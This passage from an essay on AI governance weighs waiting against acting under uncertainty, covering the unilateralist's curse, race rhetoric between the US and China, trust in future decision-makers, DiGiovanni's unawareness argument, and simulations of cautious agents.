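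The curse can also block good initiatives that need everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic participant can spoil them. Suppose five developers consider a joint pause whose true value is +1, with the same errors as before. There is a 58% chance that at least one judges the pause harmful and carries on. A developer that feels sure a pause is a mistake when the others favour it should therefore doubt its estimate as much as a lone publisher should.

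### How talk of a race can start one

In Tan's model of a race, a developer facing a prize of 3 should deploy only if its rival is more than 76% likely to deploy. Suppose two developers each put that chance at 60%, so both hold back. Then a campaign about the urgency of winning persuades each that the chance is 80%. Both now deploy, as each predicted the other would, though neither the technology nor the prize has changed.

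Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the rhetoric of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. In May 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced how American companies had used that rhetoric. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned intelligence officials as early as 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed, would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times.

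The companies' interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but the evidence about China is mixed. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through the economy. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state-led effort would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) also argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running.

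Transformer's best evidence that words can change a rival's behaviour is a single conversation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the United States published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that effect is common, American warnings weaken the people most likely to slow China down.

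Denying that there is a race is also risky, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is relaxed could fall behind. A warning about a rival should rest on evidence such as its chip purchases, training runs and safety tests, not on repeated claims by people who would profit if others believed the rival was racing.

### Whether later decision-makers deserve the choice

So far we have assumed that the person who decides after the wait is as careful as the one who started it. This matters because waiting hands the decision to someone else, even if only to new leaders of the same organisation.

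*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes the view that people unsure whether humanity's future will be good should still prevent extinction, because our descendants could choose extinction later if things went badly. It argues that descendants living in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to do so, since otherwise the future wouldn't have become terrible. It quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most future suffering to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents that would make worse decisions than people could make today.

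The publishing example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the study always finishes and the option always survives, but by then the careful developer may have been replaced by a careless one who publishes whatever the study finds. The chance that the developer is still careful is 90% if the system is good and 30% if it is harmful, perhaps because the commercial pressure that made the system dangerous also drove out the cautious staff. Waiting then gains under 10 over publishing now, because careful management matters only when the system is harmful, which is when it is least likely. Using the average chance of careful management, 66%, would put the gain at 21.

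The essay also quotes an earlier article by Lukas Gloor, who makes much the same argument and thinks people exaggerate option value. He still says it makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Our descendants will know more, and some risks will remain even after long and careful thought. One commenter complained that the essay's title was too broad, because the argument concerns extinction and doesn't show that keeping options open fails in general. Another thought option value works best when the person who waits will also make the choice.

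For most AI decisions, it is most helpful to consider who will be in charge when the wait ends. A company that delays a release for three months will probably have the same managers at the end. A government that postpones a law until after an election may not have the same ministers, and a funder who saves money for twenty years is relying on strangers. Shorter waits therefore reduce both the risk of losing the option and the risk of losing a trustworthy person to use it.

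### DiGiovanni's case against deferring

Even a successor with good values might not help. In a series of essays published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people not only have no way to weigh the consequences they can think of, but have never thought of many others and picture some only crudely. He calls this unawareness. In *AMA*, a July 2026 Q&A with readers, he gave the example of persuading people to eat less beef. Many who cared about animals probably thought this was clearly good until they noticed that people might eat chicken or fish instead, which kills far more animals for the same amount of meat.

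According to DiGiovanni, an impartial person has reason to prefer one act to another only if she can expect that an ideally informed and careful version of herself would rate it higher. If her picture of the consequences is too crude for that, she has no impartial reason to prefer either. He thinks everyone's picture of the distant future is that crude.

DiGiovanni denies that building capacity is reliably good, even though it seems to avoid the problem by letting a person gather money, knowledge and allies now and leave the choice to wiser successors. Building a movement or gaining influence over AI developers may, for example, draw attention to a dangerous technology and so speed up its development. Quieter methods, such as saving money for later, could also backfire, because others may copy the saver and fail to fund something urgent that would have done great good. Successors can't be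 counted on to repair the damage, since some of it may be irreversible by then.

DiGiovanni knows that these examples sound like nitpicking. He answers that people notice the effects they intend and neglect the rest, and that when the whole future is at stake, a neglected effect could easily outweigh the intended one. This is hard to refute, but a participant in the August discussion pointed out an odd consequence. If advanced successors could in principle see clearly, it would be strange for steps towards becoming like them to be no better justified than random acts. DiGiovanni accepts that enough information and better theory could end cluelessness, but he thinks the bar is very high and isn't sure that advanced AI could reach it.

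DiGiovanni's argument removes the impartial case for acting now as well as the impartial case for waiting. He says he never meant people to default to inaction, and he thinks they can still act on other reasons, such as honesty and compassion.

### Trusting a better-informed successor

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's essays, tries to defend deferring to another's judgment. A patient who can't follow her doctor's reasoning still learns something about two treatments when the doctor recommends one of them. Similarly, the entry argues, the verdict of a better-informed judge who cares about the same things is evidence about which act is better, even for someone who can't examine the judge's reasons.

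It then compares two policies. Under one, a person commits to act A today. Under the other, she gathers information first and lets her better-informed successor choose between A and the alternatives. Since A will still be available, any successor will choose either A or something the successor ranks above it. The present person can know this even though she can't predict what her successor will believe or why. The argument avoids one of DiGiovanni's main objections because it doesn't rely on a list of the considerations that successors might discover.

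The entry's argument holds only if gathering information removes no options and has no consequences of its own large enough to dominate the comparison. It also requires good grounds for trusting the successors, so it does not apply to the careless management in the previous example.

Competition in AI violates the first condition. If the option has only a 50% chance of surviving, half of the possible successors will be unable to choose it, and some of them will wish the developer had acted. Delay often violates the second condition too, because people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. The decision then depends on the calculation at the start of this section, in which waiting is better only if s and R are high enough. The argument does apply to delays that close off no options, such as spending the months before a parliamentary session on research that would otherwise not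 happen.

### Agents that never learn

The opposite worry is that a cautious person learns nothing by not acting. *The Learning Trap*, another response to DiGiovanni, tests this with simulations. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. The software engineer who submitted it reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. Each project has a fixed value that the agent doesn't know and that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each time the agent tries a project, it gets a noisy signal of that project's value. The table gives the average result over 300 runs for four kinds of agent.

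| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Holds one set of probabilities and updates it | 661 |
| Free-picking | Holds a range, and picks at random among the options the range doesn't rule out | 670 |
| Defaulting | Holds the same range, and acts only if a project looks good on every probability | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project at random | Near 0 |

The defaulting agent did not act once in 300 runs. Its wide range kept it from acting, so it never got the data that could have narrowed the range. The free-picking agent began with the same range, but by the hundredth choice it had cut its eleven options to fewer than two on average. The essay concludes that cluelessness does very little harm by itself, and that the damage comes from choosing the status quo in every tie.

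That conclusion depends on being able to try again. If the free-picking agent had to keep its first choice for all 500 rounds, it would earn zero on average, as the defaulting agent does, but its typical gain or loss would be almost 500. If one of the ten projects ended the game for everyone, an agent picking at random among the eleven options would have about a 61% chance of choosing that project within ten rounds, and it could then never use what it had learned.

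The essay concedes part of this. In its second simulation, the agent chooses once between two acts and never sees the outcome, and a confident best guess does no better than a coin toss.

In its third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field that yields 1 per round or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field yields 2 per round. Otherwise it causes a single loss of 50, and the agent goes back to the familiar field. Entering is better on average if p is above 51/(T + 51), where T is the number of rounds. This threshold falls from 84% with ten rounds to 9% with 500. With 500 rounds, an agent whose range for p runs from 15% to 90% should therefore enter even under the maximality rule, because entering is better on average for every probability in that range.

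But in this model a bad field harms the agent only once, because the agent then leaves. If it couldn't leave, and lost 1 in every round of a bad field, entering would be better only if p were above two-thirds, however long the game lasted. An agent with the same range for p could never decide whether to enter. The essay's case for exploring therefore fails for irreversible acts, which are the ones the option to wait concerns.

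DiGiovanni also objected that nobody knows T, the number of rounds the agent has. Exploring is better at every probability in the range above only if the agent has at least 289 rounds, and a person unsure whether she has 50 or 500 can't conclude that it is. He added that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse the conclusion. The submitter replied that they disagree about the facts, because he expects better forecasts of the next few years to improve forecasts of the distant future too.

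The simulation is a good guide for a funder with many small grants to give. A failed grant costs little and the funder can learn from it, so the funder shouldn't wait until a project looks good under every probability estimate. The simulation is a poor guide for a developer about to publish a model's weights, who has one attempt and can't undo the release. Ministers considering a licensing law are somewhere in between. Before creating an office with the power to refuse a licence, they could start with a register of advanced models, which they could learn from and abolish if necessary.
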